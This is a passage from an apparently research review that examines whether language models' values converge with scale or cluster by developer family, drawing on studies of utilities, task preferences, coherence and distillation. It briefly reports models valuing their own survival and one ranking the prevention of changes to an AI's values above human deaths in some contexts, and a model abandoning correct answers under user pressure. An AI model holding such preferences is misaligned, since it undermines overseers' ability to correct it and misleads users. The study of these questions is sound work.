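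Another study gives a reason to expect low reliability in small models. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from 104 real questions that people had asked chatbots, a Reddit forum or an advice column. GPT-4o wrote five different answers to each question. An average of 46 people rated how similar each answer was to their own thoughts, and also filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. If people who cared about security tended to identify with a certain answer, for example, Han and colleagues used that answer to measure security.

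Forty-four language models then rated the same answers. A model's score for each of Schwartz's ten basic values is its average rating of the answers relevant to that value, minus its average rating of all answers. Within a family, larger models tended to score clearly higher on some values than on others, while smaller models scored about the same on every value. These are the lowest and highest of the ten scores for some models.

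| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.37 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.26 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −0.11 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3 Opus | −0.44 | 0.79 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.85 | 0.46 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | −0.42 | 0.66 | 1.08 |

Haiku is Anthropic's smallest model type and Opus its largest. The pattern has exceptions. Claude 3 Sonnet has a flatter profile than the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, and GPT-4o mini has a wider range than GPT-4o.

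When a profile is nearly flat, a little noise can determine the order of the values. The ten scores have a standard deviation of about 0.03 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 0.025, it would account for about 70% of the variance in Haiku's scores but less than 1% in Sonnet's. Haiku's reliability would then be about 0.3, so its profile would correlate poorly with any other model's, whatever its true priorities.

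A flat profile may also be accurate. A model that rates nearly every answer "like me" may have no priorities, in which case a better test wouldn't find any. Its low correlation with other models then wouldn't mean that it holds different values.

### What remains of the convergence claim

Noise weakens correlations, so the strong models' high agreement must have another cause. Fitted utilities predicted every model's choices with accuracy well above the 50% expected from random answers, so even the weak models' answers aren't pure noise.

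Noise casts doubt on the claim that values change with scale. Small models may have different values from each other, in which case values do converge as models grow. But small models may also have much the same values as large ones and express them unreliably, or have hardly any values at all. In the last case, "convergence" is misleading because there was no earlier disagreement for growth to remove. It would be more accurate to say that values emerge with scale and are similar when they do.

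The spread between models correlates more strongly with MMLU scores (−0.98) than the measures of consistency do (about 0.8), but this doesn't settle whether noise alone explains the pattern. Averaging over overlapping groups of five models smooths out irregularities in the spread, while the measures of consistency come from single models.

### Agreement on tasks that models then perform

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, measured preferences by having a model choose one of two tasks and then do it, so its choices had consequences. The study covers 20 models from ten developers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and so includes much more capable models than the comparison of utilities did. Capability here means a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

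In one experiment, the models chose between questions of ten types. Nine types, such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgments, came from Quora. Wang and colleagues made the tenth, "leisure", by letting the models write whatever they liked and then generating questions that would prompt similar writing. In another experiment, the models chose between occupational tasks from nine sectors of the economy and started the one they chose. The table gives the median rank correlation between two models' preferences.

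| | Groups of items | Individual items |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.79 (ten types) | 0.63 |
| Occupational tasks | 0.53 (nine sectors) | 0.46 |

Most models preferred leisure questions, followed by explaining concepts and troubleshooting. All 20 disliked recommending products and making ethical judgments. Among occupational tasks, they tended to prefer professional, scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate.

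The appendix gives correlations for every pair of models but doesn't break them down by family. Only 17 of the 190 pairs come from the same developer, so the medians mostly describe models from different developers. These models clearly share many preferences about questions. However, part of the 0.79 may come from the design, because the leisure questions are based on the models' own writing and nearly every model put them first.

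Agreement on occupational tasks was weaker, and some pairs of models had correlations near zero or slightly negative. Wang and colleagues noticed that models tended to agree more with others of similar capability. They suggest that strong and weak models may be trained differently, or that some preferences appear only at higher capability.

This looks like a size-match effect, which noise alone wouldn't produce. With a true correlation of 0.8 and the reliabilities used above, the observed correlation would be 0.24 between two weak models, 0.43 between a weak and a strong model, and 0.76 between two strong models. Noise should therefore make a weak model correlate more with a strong model than with another weak one. If weak models instead correlate more with each other on occupational tasks, they must share something that strong models don't.

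That would also be hard to explain with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which gives no reason for weak models to resemble each other. But Wang and colleagues give no figure for the size of the effect. The two weakest models in the study are both Llamas, so some of the similarity among weak models could be due to family.

Position bias was especially strong on occupational tasks. Llama 3.3 70B was the most extreme case, favouring whichever task came first by odds of 257 to 1. The scores allow for this bias, but when a model nearly always picks the first option, its choices provide little information about which task it prefers. Low reliability in the scores may therefore explain part of the gap between 0.79 and 0.53.

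Position bias also affects the evidence that strong models are more consistent. On questions, the correlation between capability and circular preferences was −0.67 for all models and −0.60 without those that had strong position bias. On occupational tasks, the correlation without those models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance with 13 models left. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all models, because a model that contradicts itself is incoherent whatever the reason. That is fair for measuring coherence, but it doesn't help show that stronger models have better-defined preferences.

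### A stricter test of coherence

*Incoherent Values?* tests the same kind of utilities more strictly. It takes 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and writes seven versions of each, ordered from worst to best. For one outcome, the versions range from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before. When models compared two versions of the same outcome, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time.

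The harder test compares every rung with one fixed alternative, such as saving an alligator. A coherent model should choose the ladder outcome at least as often at each higher rung. Otherwise its preferences are circular, as when it prefers rung 4 to rung 3, rung 3 to the alligator, and the alligator to rung 4. On average, models passed this test on only 59.5% of comparisons between a ladder and an alternative.

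Model size predicted the scores poorly. Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0% and the smaller Ministral 3B scored 58.2%, while GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% and 41.3% in its two settings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1%.

The test is strict, because chance alone can put the rungs in the wrong order. In the alligator example, the model answered 20 times at each rung. If its true chance of choosing the ladder outcome is 50% at one rung and 60% at the next, its answers will put those two rungs in the wrong order about a fifth of the time. A ladder has six such steps, so even a coherent model will sometimes fail. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than the average of 59.5%, and it suggests that the link between capability and consistency is weaker than Mazeika and colleagues found.

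### What else rises with capability

Even after a correction for noise, a trend toward more agreement among models with higher benchmark scores wouldn't show that size makes models agree, because strong models differ from weak ones in several other ways that could affect their values.

Release date could be one reason models have similar preferences. Developers learn from each other's publications and products, so models from the same period may have similar training. Wang and colleagues found that a model's release date predicted the consistency of its preferences about as well as its capability did. The correlation with circular preferences on questions was −0.69 for release date and −0.67 for the intelligence index. They didn't test whether release date also predicts agreement between models.

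Release date confounds Mazeika and colleagues' comparison less, because some of the weakest models are small but recent. Alibaba released all seven Qwen2.5 models in September 2024, and they range from the weakest of the 21 models compared to the fourth strongest. A trend among these seven alone couldn't be due to release date, but the published correlation combines all the families.

*Post-training* probably matters more. Developers may train their flagship models more carefully than their small ones, and with similar aims. Han and colleagues think that instruction tuning and safety training explain why most models put benevolence and security above power. In *Incoherent Values?*, the base version of GLM-4.5, which has had only pretraining, passed the ladder test 10.1% of the time, while the post-trained version passed 70.7% or 79.5% of the time, depending on the setting. Post-training can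 therefore make a model's preferences far more consistent without making the model larger. By the formula for noise, greater consistency alone would raise the model's observed agreement with other models.

All 21 models in the comparison of utilities and all 20 in the study of tasks had gone through post-training. So neither study can show whether the agreement comes from pretraining, as Mazeika and colleagues suspect, or from companies training their assistants in similar ways.

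Many of the strongest models also reason at length before they answer, and this may shift their values in a common direction. Han and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning and found benevolence scores of 0.95 and 0.65. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the scores were 0.81 and 0.65. If developers give reasoning mostly to their best models, those models could agree more because they reason, whatever their size.

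Finally, developers increasingly train on *synthetic data*, meaning text generated by other models. DeepSeek, for example, trained several Qwen models on answers from its own model R1. If many companies use text from the same few strong models, their own models may pick up similar values along with skills. Some agreement between families would then be due to shared lineage. The effect on a trend with scale is hard to predict, because developers often use large models to train small ones as well.

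### Preferences that depend on context

All these comparisons assume that a model has one set of preferences. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* by giving models the same choices in different contexts. The models chose between two outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task, and could reason briefly before choosing. The researchers used 50 outcomes, in areas such as human life, money, animals and the AI's own survival, and fitted separate utilities for each context.

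The overall order of the outcomes was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. This is possible because the outcomes differ so much in importance, as in this invented example.

| Outcome | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A cure for Alzheimer's disease | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| A cure for malaria | 2.5 | 3.5 |
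| A coffee mug | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| A kayak | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| A nuclear war | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| An asteroid strike | −3.5 | −2.5 |

The order is reversed within every pair of similar outcomes, but the correlation is still 0.92 because cures rank above gifts, and gifts above disasters, in both columns. Likewise, a high correlation between models over 500 very different outcomes may mostly reflect easy comparisons, which nearly any person or competent model would answer the same way, so it doesn't show that models agree on difficult ones.

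The difficult comparisons also depended most on context. Rankings changed most for animals, human life and the AI's own survival, and least for world events such as nuclear war. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death there when the task was a school essay. This was true for two regions when the task was a video script and for none in the other contexts.

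Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, the ratios between the utilities of two outcomes. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The table shows how this and other measures varied between models.

| Model | Comparisons with a significant change in rank | Average change in rank | Exchange rate, highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
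| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 2.7 places | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 1.5 places | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 29% | 3.0 places | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 18% | 2.9 places | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 2.6 places | 3.68 |

By two of these measures, Claude's preferences depend most on context and the smallest Llama's depend least, but their average changes in rank are almost the same. Claude probably shows more significant changes because it answers more consistently within each context, which makes a shift of the same size easier to distinguish from noise. A capable model can therefore have precise preferences that differ between contexts.

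This weakens the convergence result, because Mazeika and colleagues asked their main questions outside of any task. They checked that GPT-4o's and GPT-4o mini's utilities stayed stable in seven languages, with different wording, and after long passages of code. But the code was unrelated to the choice, whereas Trhlik and colleagues made the choice part of the task.

Models can agree even when their preferences depend on context, since a new context may move them all in the same direction. In a separate experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had the same five models compare countries on qualities such as beauty and culture. Relative to its own average, every model favoured poorer countries more when writing a video script and richer ones more when it had no task. Strong models could still agree within each context, but checking this would require comparing their utilities in each one.

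### Similar words and different actions

Models may also agree more in the values they report than in how they behave. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang and colleagues, 2026), as summarised by Wang and colleagues, found that different models report almost identical values and agree with each other much more than people do. However, the models' behaviour often departed from the values they reported.

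Models could still act alike even if their actions don't match their words, because the gap could be the same in every model. Wang and colleagues mention a study by Buchanan and Foster (2026) that tests more directly whether models act alike. All the models in that study avoided risk in economic decisions, but some did so much more than others.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they let the models choose what to do. The 20 models wrote 400 essays on topics of their choice, and another language model described 336 of the essays as contemplative. Memory and attention were the most common themes. The models' activities varied much more when they had a computer terminal and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

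Ability explains some of these differences, since weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B often had trouble using the tools and stopped early. It is less likely to explain the difference between GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from different companies but have the same score on the intelligence index. Both are among the most capable models in the study, and they wrote similar essays but then spent their free time differently.

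## Evidence that models of one family or developer resemble each other

Strong models from different companies share many preferences, but models from the same company may share more. Several studies have found signs of this in the values and opinions models express and in how their networks represent emotions and grammar.

### Values and opinions by developer

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* looks for requests on which models disagree. The researchers took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values in each pair conflict. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph assuring a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. The researchers collected responses to more than 410,000 such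 requests from twelve models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.

Claude 4 Opus scored how far each response favoured each of the two values, from 0 to 6. The researchers kept 43,960 requests whose scores varied widely. Claude 4 Opus then listed the values that set each model's response apart from the others. The researchers sorted these values into 26 categories and counted how often each model showed each one. Claude models showed "ethical responsibility" and "intellectual integrity" more often, OpenAI's models favoured efficiency and technical excellence, and Gemini and Grok showed more "emotional depth".

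The models did not group by developer on every value. Some models showed "business effectiveness" 4.5 times as often as others, but with no clear pattern by company. The researchers suspect that developers pay less attention to such values when they shape a model's character. If so, the similarity within a company comes at least partly from deliberate choices in post-training.

They also measured how often one model in a pair showed a value when the other did. The match was moderate for Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet, and for GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. There was almost no match for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They show these results in charts and don't give a correlation for any pair.

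This is good evidence that developers influence their models' values, but two features of the design make that influence look larger than it is. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often gave responses that differed from those of nearly all the other models, so they are not a typical pair from different companies.

The selection of requests also favours disagreements between developers over disagreements between large and small models. A request was kept only if its scores had a standard deviation of at least 1.5 across the twelve models, which excludes requests that all twelve answered alike. If the five Claude models all give one score and the other seven all give another, a gap of just over 3 points is enough, but if the two "mini" models differ from the other ten in the same way, the gap has to be about 4 points.

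De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, avoided this problem by choosing their questions in advance. They used 100 pairs of opposing positions, such as "globalism" and "nationalism", along with a few harmless ones such as "cats" and "dogs". They showed a model a list of other AI agents with the position each one supported, and asked which it wanted to support. By varying the size of the majority, they could separate a model's own leaning from its tendency to follow the crowd. The chance that a model picks the first position is

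P(m) = ½ { tanh[β(m + h)] + 1 }

where m is the share of agents supporting the first position minus the share supporting the second, β is how strongly the model follows the majority, and h is its own bias. If h is 0.2, the model is undecided when m is −0.2, which means that 60% of the other agents support the second position. With an even split, it leans towards the first.

De Marzo and colleagues estimated h for nine models on every pair of positions, then correlated the results between models. Most correlations were positive, so models from different companies tended to lean the same way. But the correlations were higher within families, such as between the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. The paper gives the figures for individual pairs of models only in a chart.

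Similar size can't easily explain this. Gemma 3 12B is much closer in size to Qwen3 14B than to Gemma 3 27B, so if size mattered more than family, it should agree more with Qwen3 14B. But the open models in the study only range from 8 to 32 billion parameters, and a much larger difference in size might outweigh family. The evidence also comes mostly from one developer. If Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 count as one family, six of the seven pairs within a family are Qwen pairs. The 100 questions also cover fewer than 100 distinct issues, since gun control alone appears at least three times in slightly different words.

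Size had more to do with conformity. In all three families where De Marzo and colleagues could compare two sizes, the larger model tended to follow the majority more strongly, though the difference was pronounced only in Qwen2.5. So models of one family may hold similar opinions and still differ in how easily other agents can change those opinions.

### Direct inheritance within a family

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) gives the clearest numerical evidence that models of one family resemble each other. It had models read short passages about people feeling one of 21 emotions, such as fear or gratitude, or no particular emotion. It derived a vector for each emotion from the activations, then compared models using the method for value-structure similarity, with emotions in place of values.

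The main comparison covers five post-trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The average correlation for the ten pairs is 0.834. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B correlate at 0.919, and the other nine pairs average about 0.82. Family therefore adds roughly 0.09 to a similarity that is already high.

Larger models are hardly more alike than smaller ones in this range. The three pairs in which both models have fewer than 4 billion parameters have an average correlation of 0.825. The seven pairs with at least one larger model average 0.838, but those include the two Llamas, and without them the average is about 0.82. Only the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, stands out, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.63 with the other five. These figures are less reliable because its activations are so alike for all inputs.

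Meta made the smaller of the paper's two Llamas, Llama 3.2 3B, partly from the larger, Llama 3.1 8B. It first used *pruning*, which removes parts of a network, and then *distillation*, training the smaller network to reproduce the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The paper treats the two Llamas as evidence that models in a family stay similar across sizes, but because one was made from the other, they can't show how similar two models would be if a company had trained them separately with the same methods.

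Other figures in the study fit this explanation. The post-trained Llama 3.2 3B correlates with its own base version at 0.918, so it resembles Llama 3.1 8B as much as it resembles that base version. The base versions of the two Llamas correlate at 0.910, which suggests that most of the similarity between the two models existed before post-training.

How a model represents emotions is a poor predictor of how it behaves. The emotion representations of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B correlate at 0.813, close to the average. Yet when a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the Qwen model gave up its correct answer in eight of ten conversations, while the Llama model did so in two.

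A much broader study also finds that related models resemble each other, though it concerns grammar instead of emotions or values. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* compares 43 models from ten families, with 100 million to 14 billion parameters. It uses about 7,700 artificial sentences that differ in twelve features, such as how common a word is or whether a clause is in the middle of the sentence. For each layer of a network, the researchers measured how well these differences predict which sentences the network represents as far apart. They then shuffled one feature at a time and recorded how much worse the prediction got. The twelve results form the layer's *linguistic signature*.

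Of the facts tested about two models, release date best predicted how similar their signatures are, followed by family. Parameter count, the amount of training text and the number of layers mattered less, and the type of architecture hardly mattered.

The result counts against scale, but it doesn't clearly support family. Release date reflects everything that changed across the industry in a given period, such as training methods and data. Members of a family also tend to come out at about the same time, so the analysis may attribute some of family's effect to release date, or the reverse. The researchers group Llama 3.1 8B with the smaller Llama 3.2 models and describe both Llama 3.2 and Ministral 3 as distilled families, so direct inheritance also plays a part.

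Distillation affects how to interpret any comparison of sizes within a family. If a company trains its small model to imitate its large one, that training will make the two alike, so their similarity is weak evidence about whether size matters. Comparing two models that the company trained separately could give a different result.

### Differences within a family

Models of one family can also disagree. In the study of conflicting values, the researchers counted requests on which two models from one company differed by at least 3 points on the 7-point scale. After removing near-duplicates, they had 9,245 for Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet, 10,160 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and 21,953 for OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Some of these differences have nothing to do with values, because Anthropic runs an additional safety filter on Claude 4 Opus that blocks many requests about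 biology, including one for a study plan in synthetic biology.

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) found large differences between models of different sizes in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*. They told models to answer as a traveller of a certain age and education, gave them a list of 300 American airports, and asked how likely they were to fly to each. They compared the answers using *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and increases the more they differ.

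| Family | Small and medium | Medium and large | Small and large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (8B, 70B, 405B) | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Qwen (7B, 72B, 235B) | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Mistral (7B, 24B, 46B) | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The Llama figures are averages for 20 kinds of traveller, while those for the other two families come from a single prompt. Measured the same way, Llama's figures range from 0.17 to 0.33, so the three families are roughly comparable.

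For comparison, changing the traveller's age in the prompt produced an average divergence of 0.33. The 70- and 405-billion-parameter Llamas named the same most likely destination for only 30% of travellers. Huang and colleagues report that different families give rather different answers, and they reject the assumption that all sufficiently capable models have similar preferences. These figures only compare sizes within a family, so they can't show whether size or family matters more.

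In all three families, the small and large models are the furthest apart. This looks more like an effect of matching size, with models closer in size being more alike, than of models simply approaching a common target as they grow. If they were simply approaching a common target, the small and medium models should be the furthest apart, because they would have the most error.

The evidence for this is weak because the gap between 0.47 and 0.50 is within the margin of error and each of the other two families was tested with one prompt. The largest Qwen model also belongs to a newer generation than the other two Qwen models. Because the models were playing travellers, their answers may reflect knowledge of air travel more than their own values.

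*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models were neither consistently more nor consistently less willing than smaller ones to endorse government restrictions on rights. This held within Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Mistral, each tested at three or more sizes. The study used 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, such as by holding terrorism suspects without charge, and translated them into seven more languages. Another model rated each response from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

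This shows that size doesn't make models more or less supportive of human rights on average, but size could still affect how much they agree. Large models could have the same average as small ones and still agree more closely with each other on which restrictions are acceptable.

Samway and colleagues also tested eleven models on scenarios based on the European Convention on Human Rights. Four families had two models each, and their average scores allow a rough comparison.

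| Family | First model | Second model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4o: 2.98 | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 3.51 | 0.53 |
| Llama | Llama 3.3 70B: 2.84 | Llama 4 Maverick: 3.35 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3: 3.18 | Mistral Large 2: 3.47 | 0.29 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3 235B: 3.27 | Qwen 2.5 72B: 3.37 | 0.10 |

The average difference is 0.36 within these families and 0.48 between models from different families, but four pairs are far too few to rule out chance. The GPT and Llama pairs differ more than the average pair from different families. The two models in each of those pairs also come from different generations, and a company can change its training a great deal between generations.

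All eleven models in the main experiment, regardless of family, were more willing to accept limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, than on political and civil ones, such as a fair trial. The models came from American, Chinese and French companies, so any explanation for this agreement has to involve something the companies have in common.

### How lineage crosses family names

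One thing they have in common is training material. Two models with different names can share a lineage in at least three ways.

The most widespread is *overlapping web text*. De Marzo and colleagues say that agreement between companies' models is "not surprising", since developers train them with similar aims on overlapping collections of text. The study of linguistic signatures gives an example of what shared text might do. It compared one layer of Pythia 6.9B with layers at about the same depth in other families. The most similar layer belonged to Mamba 790M, which is about a ninth of the size and has a different architecture. The least similar belonged to Qwen3 4B, which resembles Pythia in size and architecture.

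The researchers use this example to show that neither size nor architecture determines a model's signature. They don't discuss what else Pythia and Mamba share, but both were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, and split it into tokens the same way. A comparison by family name would treat the two models as unrelated because different groups built them. A single pair of layers is weak evidence, though, and the two models are also closer in age to each other than to Qwen3.

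*Shared preference data* is a second route, and probably a more important one for values. Post-training often relies on judgments about which of two answers is better. These judgments are expensive to collect, so many developers reuse public sets. In one of them, UltraFeedback, OpenAI's GPT-4 rated answers from various other models. Any model trained on it, regardless of developer, learns which answers GPT-4 considered good. Developers also use language models as judges during training, which can pass on the judge's preferences without a shared dataset.

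The third route is *training on another developer's outputs*. In 2023, researchers at Stanford made Alpaca by training Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, so Alpaca's manner of answering came largely from OpenAI's model. DeepSeek trained both Llama and Qwen models on R1's answers, so models with different family names were trained on the same model's outputs.

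Developers can also train on a competitor's outputs by accident, because people post chatbots' answers online and companies collect them along with everything else on the web.

If researchers classify related models as unrelated, they overestimate the similarity between unrelated models and underestimate the effect of family. This can even reverse the result of a comparison between scale and family.

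In the earlier worked example where family mattered more than scale, the squared distance was 2.25 between a small and a large model of the same family, and 4.5 between two large models of different families with independent errors. Suppose those two large models had both learned from the same third model, and that this gave their errors a covariance of 1.5. The squared distance between them would fall by twice the covariance, to 1.5. They would then be closer than the two models of the same family, and scale would seem to matter more than family. But neither model would be larger or more accurate than before, and the whole change would come from their having learned from the same model.

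It isn't known how often this happens among the strongest models, because companies rarely publish their training data. If it is more common among small models, hidden lineage would make seemingly unrelated small models more alike and could hide a real effect of scale.

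## Studies that vary scale and family at once

To separate the effects of scale and family, a study needs at least two families with a small and a large model in each. Liu and colleagues used this design, although their aim was to predict how training a model on one value changes its support for others. They used Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen 3, with 8 and 30 billion. They did all the post-training themselves, starting from the pretrained versions, so the four models differ in their pretraining but not in any post-training by their developers.

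### Eight tables of related values

Claude's constitution breaks down into 211 rules. Liu and colleagues kept the concrete ones that a reader could check in a single exchange and whose opposite a model could act out. After they merged duplicates, 66 values remained. These include giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding a preachy tone, and not volunteering opinions on contested political topics.

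Each model's persona vector for a value comes from up to 1,000 responses that the model wrote under instructions to follow the value or to oppose it. The cosines between a model's 66 vectors form a table covering 2,145 distinct pairs of values. The value-structure similarity of two models is the Spearman correlation between their tables.

The study used two training setups. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), a model learns to imitate sample answers, here from 5,000 conversations that illustrate one value. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), it learns to make the better of two answers more likely, here from 4,000 pairs of answers in public datasets. Before DPO, each model learned to follow instructions from 19,748 examples unrelated to any of the 66 values. Four models and two setups give eight tables, and the 28 pairwise correlations between them average 0.84.

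Liu and colleagues seem to have taken the persona vectors from each model just before it was trained on single values. If so, the SFT tables describe raw pretrained models, and the DPO tables describe the same models after the neutral fine-tuning.

### Sorting the correlations by family and size

The paper doesn't sort its correlations by family and size, but its table has the data to do so. These are the twelve correlations between different models with the same setup, with averages calculated from them.

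| Pair of models | DPO | SFT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, different size | Olmo 0.92, Qwen 0.93 | Olmo 0.87, Qwen 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Same size, different family | small 0.90, large 0.88 | small 0.86, large 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Different family and size | 0.89, 0.88 | 0.82, 0.83 | 0.86 |

The large Qwen is closer to the small Qwen than to the large Olmo, which is the opposite of what the claim about scale predicts. Its correlation is 0.93 with the small Qwen and 0.88 with the large Olmo in the DPO setup, and 0.87 and 0.83 in the SFT setup. The large Olmo is also closer to the small Olmo than to the large Qwen, by 0.04 in both setups.

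Across families, the two small models are slightly more alike than the two large ones in both setups, so similarity does not increase with size either. Models from different families are barely more alike when they are the same size (0.87 on average) than when they are not (0.86), and this small difference comes entirely from the small pairs.

The sixteen correlations between different setups show the same pattern. They average 0.86 when the model is the same in both setups. When the models differ, the average is 0.82 if they share a family, 0.81 if they share a size, and 0.80 if they share neither.

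So family has a small advantage over size, but these differences are too small to be sure of. Tables from different layers of one model correlate at a little over 0.9 on average, so a different choice of layer could easily move a result by a few hundredths. Liu and colleagues chose the layers for the small models by testing which ones steered behaviour best, then used the same relative depth for the large models without testing again. The twelve correlations also come from only four models, so they are far from independent.

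The range of sizes is also narrow. The large Olmo has between four and five times as many parameters as the small one. The large Qwen, Qwen-3-30B-A3B, is the smallest of the four models by active parameters (about 3 billion), so by that measure the study has only one large model and no large pair to compare. The result therefore counts against an effect of stored parameters between 7 and 32 billion, but it is little evidence about the gap between a 3-billion-parameter model and a frontier model.

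### How much a high correlation means

All these correlations are high, which leaves little room for scale or family to make a difference. They may be high partly because many of the values are obviously related. Nearly any competent model would place giving useful medical guidance close to giving useful legal guidance. For each value, Liu and colleagues also gave every model the same prompts, written by one of Google's Gemini models.

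The similarity also extends beyond values. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compares the cosines between 1,036 concepts in three models and concludes that any one of them can stand in for the others on broad questions about which concepts cluster together. If models generally arrange concepts in similar ways, they probably arrange values in similar ways too.

Yet values can group differently in two models even when the models' tables correlate highly. Liu and colleagues also made tables for 266 values that Claude had expressed in conversations with users, one from an Olmo model with 32 billion parameters and one from the small Qwen. The tables correlated at 0.82. But when they sorted the values into four groups using each model's vectors, the two groupings had an adjusted Rand index of only 0.24, where 1 means the groupings are identical and about 0 means they match no better than chance.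 A group of values about rigorous work was much the same in both, but some of the Qwen model's other groups were split up in the Olmo model's grouping.

Shared post-training may also make families more alike. Across families, the average correlation is 0.84 in the SFT setup and 0.89 in the DPO setup. If the DPO tables do come from models after the neutral fine-tuning, fewer than 20,000 examples unrelated to the values raised the correlation between families by about as much as belonging to the same family does. But noise could also explain the difference, because raw pretrained models follow instructions poorly and their responses for and against a value may differ less cleanly.

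All of this concerns which values go together, not how the models rank them, so it tests the claim about scale only indirectly.

### How training on one value affects the others

Liu and colleagues also measured behaviour. After training a model on one value, they tested it on all 66 and calculated how much each score had changed. If a is the score before training and a′ the score after, the effect is

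(a′ − a) / (1 − a) when the score rises, and (a′ − a) / a when it falls.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the remaining gap, so the effect is 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5. On average, training on a value closed 26% to 42% of the gap for that value, depending on the model and setup, and had smaller effects on the other values.

For the 49 values used in both setups, this produces a 49 × 66 table of effects for each model and setup. An appendix gives the correlations between these tables. Sorting the correlations in the same way gives these averages.

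| Pair of models | Same setup | Different setups |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | – | 0.65 |
| Same family, different size | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Same size, different family | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Different family and size | 0.92 | 0.65 |

The training setup makes a large difference here, while family and size make almost none. Two models that differ in both family and size respond to the same training in nearly the same way. Training one model in two different ways produces versions that are no more similar to each other than to an unrelated model.

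The DPO and SFT setups differ in more than the training method, so it isn't possible to tell which difference matters. SFT used twice the learning rate. The DPO data came from six existing collections of answers, while a newer Qwen model wrote the SFT data. DPO also started from models that could already follow instructions.

Both Olmo models were fine-tuned on SFT data written by a Qwen model, so some of the agreement between families in that setup may come from having the same teacher model. The same Qwen model also graded the behaviour of all the models, which could add to the agreement in both setups.

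These tables record changes, and models can change in the same way without ending up with the same values. Suppose one model starts at 0.2 on honesty and another at 0.8. If training closes half of each model's gap to 1, the effect is the same for both, but they end at 0.6 and 0.9.

Even so, the result suggests that commercial models from the same family may resemble each other because each company has its own post-training recipe. Liu and colleagues replaced these recipes with shared ones. If most of what distinguishes Claude from GPT comes from post-training, doing this would remove most of the effect of family before measuring it.

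An earlier pilot, *may research note*, fits this explanation. It trained models on nine prohibitions, such as not telling white lies and not using stereotypes, and measured how training on each affected the other eight. Retraining Olmo 2 7B on different samples of the data gave effects that correlated at about 0.8 across runs, which shows how noisy the measurement is. Olmo 2 7B's effects correlated at about 0.63 with those of Tulu 3.1 8B, the Llama-based model with post-training like Olmo 2's.

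The researchers then added Olmo 2 32B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The effects of training correlated across these models too, but Olmo 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B were noticeably less alike than the other pairs. So Olmo 2 7B was more like the much larger Olmo 2 32B, and more like a model with a different base but similar post-training, than like Qwen 2.5 7B, which matched it only in size.

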